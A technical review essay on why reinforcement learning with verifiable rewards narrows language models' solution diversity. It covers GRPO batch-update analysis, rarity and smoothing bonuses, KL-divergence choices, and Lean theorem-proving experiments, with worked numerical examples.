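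Some of the gains persisted over many attempts. On Boxnet, a planning task, ProRL-1.5B solved 49% of the problems in 16,384 attempts and the base model solved 35%. On puzzles about colouring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL-1.5B solved 88% at the first attempt, while the base model solved almost none at the first attempt and 90% after 4,096. On other tasks, the base model did better when given many attempts. On questions about family relationships, the trained model scored 84% in one attempt and only 88% in 1,024, whereas the base model rose from 14% to 100%. The answers are kinship terms, so guessing may have helped the base model. Longer training extended what the model could do on some tasks and narrowed it on others, and the losses were larger than the gains over all the questions in the table above.

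The order of training stages may matter more than the length of training. Zhou and Li compared successive versions of OLMo-3 7B, an open model that went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferred and rejected answers, and finally RLVR. Across six mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 0.447 to 0.613 between the fine-tuned and final versions, and pass@64 rose from 0.781 to 0.828, while the variety of first calculations hardly changed. When RLVR started directly from Qwen2.5-7B, pass@64 barely changed, from 0.754 to 0.760, and the variety of first calculations fell by 30%. The two models also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stages, and 64 attempts may be too few to show an earlier version overtaking a later one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable order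 of problems can also take a model past its base.

### From small models to the systems of late 2026

Nearly all of these measurements come from open models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, plus a few with 32 billion, and from problems whose answers were already known. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, but Yue and colleagues' claim could still hold, because it compares a trained model with its own base model. Outsiders cannot repeat that comparison for the strongest closed systems because they cannot sample those systems' base models thousands of times. Wu and colleagues' counts suggest that losses shrink as models grow, since losses were about 1% at 14 billion parameters, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

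The open problems show why, even if RLVR only sharpens the base model's output distribution, we can infer little from that about what the trained model can achieve. Imagine a proof that needs 20 separate ideas, each of which the base model would produce with probability 0.01 when it is needed. The chance of producing the whole proof is 10⁻⁴⁰, too small for any feasible number of attempts. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 0.5, the chance becomes about one in a million, which is within reach of a large search with a verifier. The base model could already produce every idea, and training only made each one more likely. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for the graph-colouring gains, in which the base model may manage individual steps but rarely combines them into a complete solution.

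By the same arithmetic, losing alternative first steps matters more on hard problems than on easy ones. A model that always works forwards on a school problem still gets the answer. On an open problem, the usual first step may be the one that has already failed, and a model that rarely tries another will keep repeating that failure even over many attempts. Testing whether a reward for correctness contributes anything beyond pure sharpening requires the controlled comparison described in a later case.

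## Small training batches, and rewards that favour rarer correct solutions

The optimum of KL-penalized reward multiplies the probability of every correct path by the same factor, so training toward it should never make a model lose any correct solutions. Trained models lose some even with the penalty. One likely reason is that training uses very small samples. GRPO typically draws 8 to 32 responses per problem, then raises the probability of the correct ones and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. A correct solution the model writes once in a hundred attempts will usually be missing from such a sample.

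Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, work out what an update does to the missing solutions.

### One batch, worked by hand

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If half of the responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Fan and colleagues sort responses into modes and derive the distribution toward which a single group of G responses pushes the model:

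q(i) = p(i) exp(nᵢAᵢ / (βG)) / Z

Here p is the model before the update, nᵢ is the number of times mode i occurs in the group, Aᵢ is its advantage, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In the ideal optimum, the exponent is Aᵢ/β regardless of how often mode i occurs. In the batch formula, the exponent grows with nᵢ. If a mode does not occur in the group, its exponent is zero, so its new probability is its old probability divided by Z, whether or not the mode is correct.

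The problem from the first section has three correct paths, one common wrong path and 25 rare wrong ones. Suppose a group of four responses contains path 1 twice, the common wrong path once and a rare wrong path once. With β = 0.5, the exponent is 1 for path 1 and −0.5 for the two wrong paths in the group. The last column gives the ideal optimum for the same advantages.

| | Before | Times sampled | Factor | After the batch | Ideal optimum |
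|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct path 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 2.72 | 0.445 | 0.435 |
| Correct path 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.123 | 0.326 |
| Correct path 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.082 | 0.217 |
| Wrong path, answer B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.149 | 0.012 |
| 25 rare wrong paths together | 0.25 | 1 | 0.61 for the sampled one | 0.201 | 0.010 |
| Correct mass | 0.45 | | | 0.650 | 0.978 |

Z is 1.22. Accuracy on one attempt rises from 0.45 to 0.65, but paths 2 and 3 each lose 18% of their probability. This is over-sharpening, and it occurs even though the verifier made no errors. A group of four misses both paths 32% of the time, compared with 10% for a group of eight.

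Whether the unsampled modes fall depends on Z. Because eˣ is at least 1 + x, Fan and colleagues can bound it from below. Their bound simplifies to

Z ≥ 1 + (s/β) × (average probability of the correct samples − average probability of the wrong samples),

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Whenever the correct samples were likelier than the wrong ones on average, Z exceeds one and every unsampled mode loses probability. This becomes the usual situation as a model gets good at a problem. The reverse can happen early on. If the group had contained path 3 once and the common wrong path three times, Z would have been 0.96, and paths 1 and 2 would each have gained about 4%.

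I would not lean too heavily on the word "optimum" here.

Fan and colleagues present the formula as the maximum of the batch objective, but in a very large group nᵢ/G approaches the mode's own probability, so the exponent approaches p(i)Aᵢ/β rather than the Aᵢ/β of the ideal case. The formula instead matches a single gradient step (a small change in the direction that improves the objective fastest) for a model with one adjustable score per mode and a step size of 1/β. On this reading, a likely correct path becomes more probable relative to a rare one even when the group is large enough to contain both. Only the KL penalty moves the ratio of their probabilities back, over many later steps, and its effect is weak or absent when β is 0.001 or zero.

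### A classifier with two correct labels

Fan and colleagues illustrate the collapse with a tiny classifier that takes a fixed vector of four numbers in place of an image and labels it Cat, Dog, Persian or Siamese. They trained it for 500 steps on the Persian vector alone and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian", since a Persian is a cat.

The classifier always ended up giving only one of the two correct labels, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups delayed this collapse but did not prevent it. Collapse was fastest with raw rewards, slower when the average was subtracted, and slowest when the result was also divided by the standard deviation. Momentum and the AdamW optimizer, which carry information from past gradients into later steps, generally made the collapse worse. Fan and colleagues also use AdamW for their language models.

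### How the loss spreads to other problems

All problems share the model's parameters, so an update on one problem changes the answers to others. Fan and colleagues call this semantic coupling. They consider two related problems and compare two outputs on the second problem, one that appeared in the batch for the first problem and one that did not. Under a linear approximation of the network, with simplifying assumptions about how similar the gradients are, the guaranteed boost to the sampled output exceeds the largest possible boost to the other by a factor of about

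c(λ/ρ + G − 1) − 1.

Here c is the share of the update that goes to the sampled output, λ is how strongly an update on one output affects that output, and ρ is how strongly it affects other outputs. With c = 0.5, λ/ρ = 4 and G = 8, the factor is 4.5. After normalization, the output with the smaller boost can lose probability even if it is correct.

In the classifier, training on Persian reduced the probability of answering "Siamese" for a Siamese. This probability fell faster when the two vectors were more similar and, unlike the collapse on Persian itself, when groups were larger. This test is harder to interpret than the first because "cat" is also a correct answer for a Siamese, so the measured drop includes both shifts to another correct label and real mistakes. The classifier also never trained on Siamese, whereas a language model trains on many kinds of problem in turn.

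Better evidence comes from language models. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with repeated sampling from the base model, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B. It counted how many training questions each approach had solved at least once after the same number of responses. Reinforcement learning solved questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more.

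During training, the models produced fewer distinct answers than the base model, even on questions they had not yet solved. This would be surprising if training on one question did not affect the others, because when every response to a question is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the reward for that question does not change the model. Concentrating the output distribution on solved questions had also narrowed it on unsolved ones.

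### Shifting weight to harder problems

To keep Z down, Fan and colleagues first consider dividing each advantage by the probability of the response. This removes the leading term from their bound, leaving Z ≥ 1, so unsampled modes would still lose a little probability. They reject this idea because the probabilities of whole responses vary so much that the updates become unstable. Instead, they multiply the advantage of each correct response by the number of wrong responses in its group. In a group of eight, a single correct response gets seven times its original weight, but if seven responses are correct, their weights stay the same.

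In Fan and colleagues' formula, this multiplier is never below one, so it cannot lower Z on the current problem. Any benefit must come from training relatively less on problems the model already solves reliably.

The method was tested on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, pass@8 was 1.9 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO, and single-attempt accuracy was 1.4 to 1.6 points higher. These are peak scores from checkpoints taken every 50 steps, which inflates the results for every method. Eight attempts are also too few to show whether the models kept their rarest solutions.

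A second method trains a smaller network to recognise which outputs have come up often, and subtracts a multiple of that network's scores from the model's scores before sampling new responses. Adding this to the first method and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised pass@8 on OlympiadBench from 58.9 to 60.1, but generating responses took five times as long.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason to stop training on solved problems. If the chance of a correct answer is c, pass@k increases with c at a rate of k(1 − c)ᵏ⁻¹, which is close to zero once c is well above 1/k. A problem with one correct response in eight has an estimated c of 1/8, and at that value pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further updates on the problem can barely raise its pass@256, but they keep concentrating probability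 on the paths that sampling favours.

One success in eight could be luck. If the chance of success per attempt is c = 0.001, pass@256 is 0.23, but a group of eight attempts still contains a success 0.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues allow for this by averaging over all values of c, which they treat as equally likely beforehand. The expected benefit of an update for pass@256 is then 8.73 for a problem with no successes and 0.27 for a problem with one. If the training set were full of nearly impossible problems, treating all values of c as equally likely would understate the value of problems with one success. The argument also considers only the problem being trained on, and updates on solved problems can still build skills that carry over to others.

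In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. The share of problems for which at least seven of eight responses were correct grew from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight responses were wrong, so no correct solution was directly reinforced. Pass@256 still rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. Fan and colleagues' formula may explain this: when every sampled mode has a negative advantage, Z is below one, so all the unsampled modes gain probability, including any correct ones. Ordinary GRPO would skip these problems because identical rewards give zero advantages, but Chen and colleagues avoid this by using rewards of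 +1 and −1.

Their full method weights each problem by its expected benefit for pass@16. With eight responses per problem, the weights are 6.0 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three, and the method leaves out problems with four or more. It builds on an existing method that gives correct responses less weight than wrong ones. Each table cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent.

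| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Existing method, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Existing method, 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Weighted by expected benefit | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

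On the first three benchmarks, the weighting mostly prevents a loss at 256 attempts, and stopping training after five passes has much of the same effect. The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. Chen and colleagues used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

### A bonus for unlikely proofs

Weighting by problem treats common and rare solutions to the same problem alike. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) distinguishes between them in theorem proving. It uses Lean, a formal language in which software checks every step of a proof, so a model cannot pass by guessing the final answer.

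Andre He and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs for each. The trained model did better than the original when given up to about 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when given several hundred. To find out why, they ranked each theorem's 32 proofs by their probability under the original model and checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. Training had often raised the probability of the correct proofs that were already most likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones. They call this rank bias.

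Rare proofs matter most when the model gets many attempts at each theorem. If training multiplies the chance of solving a theorem in a single attempt by 1.2, a theorem that starts at 1/2 gains nothing measurable over 512 attempts, because the model was already almost certain to solve it at least once. For a theorem that starts at 1/512, the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%.

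Missing samples cannot explain rank bias, since every proof in the ranking had been in a training group. He et al. also rule out the GRPO objective, which gives equal weight to the same relative increase in probability for rare and common proofs, and they attribute the bias to the optimizer. Shared parameters plausibly contribute. The run went through the theorems only once, so nearly all the updates between the first and last measurements of a proof's probability were on other theorems. Those updates would tend to favour the styles of proof that the model already used most.

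Their remedy reduces the reward for correct proofs that the model already finds likely:

rᵢ = Rᵢ × (1 − β_rank × (G − rankᵢ) / G)

Rᵢ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, rank 1 is the likeliest proof in the group, and β_rank is 0.25. If the likeliest and least likely proofs in a group of four are correct and the other two are wrong, the correct proofs get rewards of 0.81 and 1. After GRPO's normalization, their advantages are 0.78 and 1.19 instead of 1 for both, so training reinforces the rare proof about 50% more strongly than the likeliest one. Wrong proofs still get a reward of 0, and the method skips groups whose proofs are all correct or all wrong.

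He and colleagues also found that taking two or three gradient steps on each batch helps. GRPO stops raising a response's probability once it has risen by a set proportion. Likely proofs reach this limit first, so the later steps act mainly on the rare ones. Each extra step adds about 70 seconds to the roughly 190 seconds a batch otherwise takes.

The original model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. The GRPO run solved 7,860 during training. A run with two steps per batch solved 8,008, and adding the rarity bonus raised this to 8,065. The last two runs also used a KL penalty five times larger. On its own, the larger penalty stopped the decline over many attempts but hardly improved on the original model. The bonus slightly reduced accuracy at one and two attempts.

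### Differential smoothing

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, presented at ICML 2026, attribute the collapse to two biases. One is selection bias, which means that training more often finds, and therefore reinforces, correct paths that were already likely. With eight samples, the chance of finding our path 1 is 83%, compared with 57% for path 3 and under 1% for a path with probability 0.001.

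Under reinforcement bias, a correct path gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. Gai and colleagues prove this for when the verifier has found every correct path, and they describe it as another cause of sharpening. But a proportional gain multiplies the probability of every correct path by the same factor, as the ideal optimum does, so each path keeps its share of the total correct probability. Unlike selection bias, reinforcement bias therefore cannot narrow the set of correct solutions by itself.

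The repair does not depend on that claim. An established way to preserve diversity is an entropy bonus, which rewards unlikely outputs by subtracting γ log p(y) from the reward of every path y. It treats unlikely mistakes as generously as unlikely solutions. Differential smoothing subtracts the term only for correct paths and adds a similar one for wrong paths:

correct: r(y) = 1 − γₚ log p(y)

wrong: r(y) = γₙ log p(y)

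An entropy penalty is the entropy bonus with its sign reversed. With the KL penalty, the optimum gives a correct path a weight of p^(1 − γₚ/β) times e^(1/β), and a wrong path a weight of p^(1 + γₙ/β). The exponent below one makes the weights of correct paths more even, while the exponent above one concentrates the weight of wrong paths on the likeliest of them. The table shows our example with β = 0.5 and every γ at 0.25.

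| | Penalized reward only | Entropy bonus on all paths | Entropy penalty on all paths | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct path 1 | 0.381 | 0.286 | 0.437 | 0.380 |
| Correct path 2 | 0.286 | 0.248 | 0.284 | 0.329 |
| Correct path 3 | 0.191 | 0.202 | 0.154 | 0.269 |
| Wrong path, answer B | 0.077 | 0.047 | 0.109 | 0.019 |
| 25 rare wrong paths together | 0.065 | 0.216 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
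| Correct mass | 0.858 | 0.736 | 0.875 | 0.978 |
| Path 3's share of the correct mass | 22% | 27% | 18% | 27% |

The bonus evens out the correct paths but more than triples the probability of the rare mistakes. Differential smoothing avoids that increase. It also puts more total probability on correct paths, but part of this gain arises because log p is negative, so the extra terms widen the reward gap between correct and incorrect paths. A smaller β would have the same effect.

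Gai and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 compares the two methods more fairly, by holding both to the same distance from the base model. They say it shows that differential smoothing is better than the entropy bonus in both correctness and diversity. They measure diversity by σ, a normalized variance over correct paths, with a lower σ defined as more diverse. But in the theorem, σ is at least as high under differential smoothing, so by their definition it is no more diverse than the bonus. The proof does not support a diversity advantage for either method, because it sets γ/β to the same value for both. This makes the shares among correct paths identical, as in the table, where path 3 has 27% under both. The proof does support the claim that differential smoothing can match the bonus in diversity while being at least as accurate.

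In training, Gai and colleagues add these terms to GRPO's advantages, using the current model's log-probabilities and γ values between 0.002 and 0.03. On Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored about four points higher than with GRPO alone at every number of attempts plotted. On mathematics benchmarks, gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and from 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64. They also tried He and colleagues' bonus on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training collapsed when β_rank was 0.15 or more, and 0.05 worked best.

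In one comparison that extends to 8,192 attempts, GRPO was 9.5 points ahead of the base model at one attempt and 3.8 behind at 8,192. Differential smoothing was 12.7 points ahead of the base model at one attempt and 1.6 ahead at 8,192. Between 16 and 128 attempts, however, it matched GRPO or scored up to half a point lower, so the improvement is slightly less uniform than Gai and colleagues suggest.

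### Why an entropy bonus helps on some tasks

A uniform entropy bonus raised pass@8 on Countdown and lowered it on mathematics, and an entropy penalty had the opposite effects. Gai and colleagues attribute this to how many different solutions a typical problem has in each task, which they estimated by asking a GPT-5 model about 200 problems from each.

| Task | Estimated solutions per problem | pass@8 with GRPO | pass@8 with entropy bonus |
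|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | 47.1 | 38.1 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 78.6 | 72.6 |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Countdown | 15.7 | 73.4 | 76.8 |

The bonus spreads probability over unlikely paths, whether or not they are correct. A fair number of these paths are alternative solutions on Countdown, but on a logic puzzle with one consistent answer, nearly all of them are mistakes, like the 25 rare wrong paths in our example. The results fit this explanation, but they come from four tasks that also differed in model and training set-up.

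### Counting answers instead of paths

Song and colleagues count final answers because the number of possible texts is enormous. Even after heavy sampling, the base model gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. Their basic bonus for an answer is 1/√N, where N is the number of times that answer has come up for that question during training. This bonus helped models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results, perhaps because it led them to keep returning to answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus worked better. An answer then earns a bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that.

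Another version penalizes answers that repeat within the current group, regardless of history. At the end of training, it gave better results over many attempts. On unsolved questions, groups of eight responses contained 5.4 distinct answers on average, compared with 4.8 under GRPO.

On solved questions the figure was 2.28 for both. The lack of a difference matters little, since extra answers there would mostly be wrong. But a bonus based on answers does not distinguish between two correct methods, so it does nothing directly to stop a model from dropping one of them. It also works only on problems with a manageable set of possible answers, which rules out proofs.

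## Theorem proving in Lean with an explicit target of correct proofs

The repairs in the previous case mostly keep the usual objective and change how much each sample counts. Kruszewski and colleagues instead start with the distribution they want the trained model to have, which is the base model's distribution with the wrong outputs removed, and then look for a training method that gets close to it.

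They test the idea on theorem proving in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, which He and colleagues also used. One valid proof is enough to prove a theorem, however many earlier attempts failed. A majority vote would discard a correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts, but Lean can identify it, so a user can obtain the success rate that pass@256 measures.

### Removing the wrong proofs

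Let p(y) be the base model's probability of a proof y, and let v(y) be 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. The filtered target is

p\*(y) = p(y) v(y) / m,

where m is the correct mass. To see why this is the closest always-correct distribution to the base model, take any distribution q that produces only correct proofs. Wherever q is positive, p(y) equals m times p\*(y). Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

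KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p\*) + ln(1/m).

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p\*. In the running example, where m is 0.45, the filtered target has a divergence of 0.80 from the base model, while a model that always writes path 1 has a divergence of 1.61.

RLVR with a small KL penalty has almost the same target. Its optimum gives wrong paths a total probability of (1 − m) / (1 − m + m e^(1/β)). This is also its total variation distance from the filtered target (the largest gap between the probabilities the two assign to any event). In the example, the distance is 0.14 at β = 0.5 and 0.00006 at β = 0.1.

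The training signal behaves differently. If π is the current model, each update changes the probability of a sampled path in proportion to

v(y)/β − ln(π(y)/p(y)),

less a baseline. The first term depends only on whether the proof is correct. All the information about drift from the original proportions is in the second. At β = 0.001, the first term is 1,000 for any correct proof, while the second is only −4.6 for a proof that has become a hundred times more likely than in the base model. Noise from small batches can easily hide a correction of that size. At β = 0 the objective drops the second term altogether, and training becomes plain reward maximization.

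### Why a weak penalty can favour a narrower model

Dymetman examines this limit, where infinitely many distributions always produce correct proofs and so earn the same reward. A small penalty favours the filtered target, but only over other models that are equally accurate.

That condition matters because a real network may be unable to represent the filtered target. To match it, the model has to adjust the probability of each possible next token by the chance that continuing from that token will lead to a valid proof. This is much harder to learn than repeating one memorized proof, which only requires putting high probability on one token at each position.

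Suppose a network can reach only one of two compromises in our example. The broad model is correct 80% of the time and keeps the three correct paths in their original proportions. The narrow model is correct 90% of the time, but its correct answers all use path 1. If both distribute their errors as the base model does, the broad model's divergence from the base model is 0.26 and the narrow model's is 1.18. The narrow model's reward is 0.1 higher and its penalty is 0.93β larger, so it scores higher when β is below about 0.11. At β = 0.001, an accuracy gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point would offset the added penalty for dropping two of the three correct paths.

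Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction about language models, not a theorem. The 27-sequence example from the first section supports it. Some of the loss in that example also depends on the path of training. When the model family contained the filtered target, starting from the solution for a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse.

### Divergences between forward and reverse KL

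Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered target and change the measure of distance to it. They use a family of divergences with a parameter δ between 0 and 1:

D(π, p\*) = (1 − Σ π(y)^δ p\*(y)^(1−δ)) / (δ(1 − δ))

This becomes the forward KL as δ approaches 0 and the reverse KL as δ approaches 1. The reverse KL is infinite for the filtered target, but the divergence is finite for every δ strictly between 0 and 1.

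At δ = 0.5, the broad model is closer to the filtered target than the narrow one, with a divergence of 0.42 against 1.47. At δ = 0.99, the narrow model is closer, with 10.7 against 20.0. The order switches at about δ = 0.87. Kruszewski and colleagues prove more generally that near δ = 1, a term of about (1 − correct mass) / (1 − δ) outweighs the rest of the divergence, so minimizing the divergence is nearly the same as maximizing accuracy.

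Training needs a score for each sampled proof. Differentiating the divergence and dropping a constant factor gives what they call a pseudo-reward, which they cap at 10:

R(y) = min((p\*(y)/π(y))^(1−δ) − 1, 10)

A wrong proof always scores −1. A correct proof's score depends on whether the current model writes it too often or too rarely compared with the target. The table shows the scores at a point in training where path 1 has become too likely and path 3 has almost disappeared.

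| | Target | Current model | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct path 1 | 0.444 | 0.60 | −0.26 | −0.14 | −0.0003 |
| Correct path 2 | 0.333 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.0005 |
| Correct path 3 | 0.222 | 0.05 | 3.44 | 1.11 | 0.0015 |
| Any wrong path | 0 | 0.15 in total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The update subtracts the average score of the other samples for the same theorem. At δ = 0.999, all correct paths score nearly the same, as they would under an ordinary reward. At δ = 0, training moves the model strongly toward path 3 and slightly away from path 1, even though path 1 is correct.

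At δ = 0, with a fixed set of samples from the base model, the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on verified proofs. Sampling from the current model instead produces more valid proofs as training proceeds. It also produces new ones, so the model cannot overfit a fixed set.

The formula for p\* requires the base model's success rate m, which is unknown in advance. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated it during training as the average of p(y)v(y)/π(y) over the current samples, with a floor of 0.0001. A correct proof that the current model writes three times as often as the base model therefore has a weight of one third in the average. They used four samples per theorem and found no clear advantage in estimating m beforehand from 128 base-model samples.

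Using four samples may still limit the method. If the estimate uses only the four proofs being scored, the ratios p\*/π in each group average one. A lone correct proof then always has a ratio of 4, whether it is common or rare, so training can account for rarity only by comparing correct proofs within a group. No ratio could exceed 4, so the cap of 10 would never apply. But training is reportedly unstable without the cap when δ is 0.5 or less, so the code may differ from the written description.

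### Results on 200 theorems

The experiments start from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues used for their rarity bonus. Kruszewski and colleagues took about 10,000 solvable theorems from the Lean Workbook collection, held out 200 for testing, and trained for 200 steps with 512 sampled proofs per step. Each test theorem counts for half a percentage point in the pass@256 column. The last column gives the entropy over tactics, the commands that break a proof goal into simpler ones.

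| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Tactic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 2.81 |
| Training directly on pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 | 2.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 1.64 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 2.67 |
| GRPO with rarity bonus | 67.7 | 86.0 | 2.13 |
| ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm | 69.5 | 84.5 | 1.86 |
| δ = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 2.64 |
| δ = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 2.65 |
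| δ = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 2.62 |
| δ = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 2.34 |
| δ = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 2.04 |
| δ = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 | 1.60 |

Raising δ mostly increases accuracy and reduces coverage. At δ = 0.995 the model slightly beats GRPO on both measures, and at δ = 0.25 it has the best coverage of all. GRPO without a penalty proved 11 fewer theorems than the base model in 256 attempts. On one test theorem, it wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

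The improvement over the base model's coverage is small. At δ = 0.25, three theorems that the base model had proved became unsolvable, which implies that seven others became solvable. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The gap of 15 theorems between δ = 0.25 and GRPO is much less likely to be due to chance.

Simpler methods come close to the curve at particular points. The rarity bonus roughly matches δ = 0.9, though it used 32 proofs per theorem and the new method used four. GRPO with a strong penalty is about one point behind δ = 0 on both measures. The new method's main advantage is therefore that one adjustable parameter covers the whole range.

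None of these runs came near its target. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct proof by about 22,000, so a model that starts with a 0.01 probability of proving a theorem should end with one above 0.99. A pass@1 of 61% is far below that, even allowing for the difficulty of unseen theorems. The differences in the table may therefore reflect how each method moves the model in 200 steps as much as the distribution it would eventually reach. Kruszewski and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the two. They suggest raising δ gradually during training to test whether the final model keeps more diversity than one trained at a high δ throughout.

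### Is the divergence at fault, or the target?

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the filtered target is sound and that using reverse KL to approach it causes the loss of diversity. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the target instead. They argue that a collapsed model is often the correct solution to the objective, so a better optimizer would only find it more reliably.

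Their example compares two outputs' probabilities at the optimum, as described in the first section. Even a slight difference in reward can make the target narrow. At β = 0.001, a length penalty of 0.005 on the longer of two correct proofs divides its probability relative to the shorter one by about 150. If the rewards are equal, lowering β does not raise the rarer proof's relative probability.

Nor does it help to reverse the penalty. With the penalty β KL(p‖q) in place of β KL(q‖p), setting the derivative to zero gives the optimum

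q(y) = β p(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. All correct paths have the same reward, so they all have the same denominator. In our example with β = 0.5, the correct mass is 0.79 instead of 0.86, and the three correct paths are still in the ratio 4:3:2. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that the usual intuition about forward KL does not carry over to penalties.

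Their remedy is to change the rewards. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation takes a good output that the base model finds likely as an anchor, and gives every other good output the reward

r(y) = r(anchor) + β ln(p(anchor)/p(y)).

The added term exactly cancels the base model's preference. With path 1 as the anchor and β = 0.5, the reward is 1.14 for path 2 and 1.35 for path 3, and the optimum gives each of the three paths a probability of 0.30. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on language models, using tasks with and without a verifier, and on a model that designs molecules. They report that the change increases diversity without reducing quality, and that it works with either direction of KL where the unmodified objective fails.

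The added reward shrinks with β. At β = 0.001, path 3 earns an extra 0.0007, and if a batch is too noisy for the KL penalty to have much effect, this bonus could also be lost in the noise. The bonus is larger when log-probabilities differ more, and long proofs can differ far more than these paths. A uniform distribution over texts is also not uniform over methods. If one argument has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has two, the first gets almost all the probability.

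The two groups agree on the formula for the optimum, and much of their disagreement depends on which loss of diversity needs explaining. With right-or-wrong rewards, the target analysis explains why RLVR does not make a rare proof common, but not why a model becomes narrower than its base. The explanations based on limited networks, reverse KL and small batches account better for that narrowing. When rewards are graded, as with length penalties or scores from a preference model, GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger case, because the target itself is narrow and a divergence that matches it more closely will reproduce that narrowness.

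Neither account fully explains why GRPO lost 11 theorems, because pass@256 does not fall when a model only drops alternative proofs. For it to fall on held-out theorems, habits learned from the training theorems must also displace the tactics that other theorems need. The drop in tactic entropy from 2.81 to 1.64 fits this explanation, as does the evidence from the previous case that updates on one problem narrow the answers to others.

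*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to maximizing expected reward, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads to the reward-proportional targets of the next case.

### Forward KL as rehearsal

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also blame reverse KL, and they test alternatives outside theorem proving. Their method samples eight answers to each training problem from the base model and sets aside the problems that the model nearly always solves. It trains on the remaining problems for reward, without a penalty. On the easy problems it set aside, it ignores the reward and only penalizes divergence from the base model, using stored correct answers. With forward KL, this amounts to rehearsal,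 since the model keeps practising answers it could already give.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write SQL queries. Bird is the benchmark closest to the training data, while Spider uses other databases. The last column shows the average result on six mathematics benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence.

| | Bird, greedy decoding | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
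|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on easy problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon on easy problems | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL performed almost identically. On tasks unlike the training data, forward KL preserved the model's mathematical ability, while reverse KL did worse than no penalty. All four trained models scored below the base model at 16 attempts on both SQL benchmarks. Applying both parts of the method to every problem raised Bird pass@16 to 76.6, above the base model, but lowered greedy accuracy to 57.4, below GRPO.

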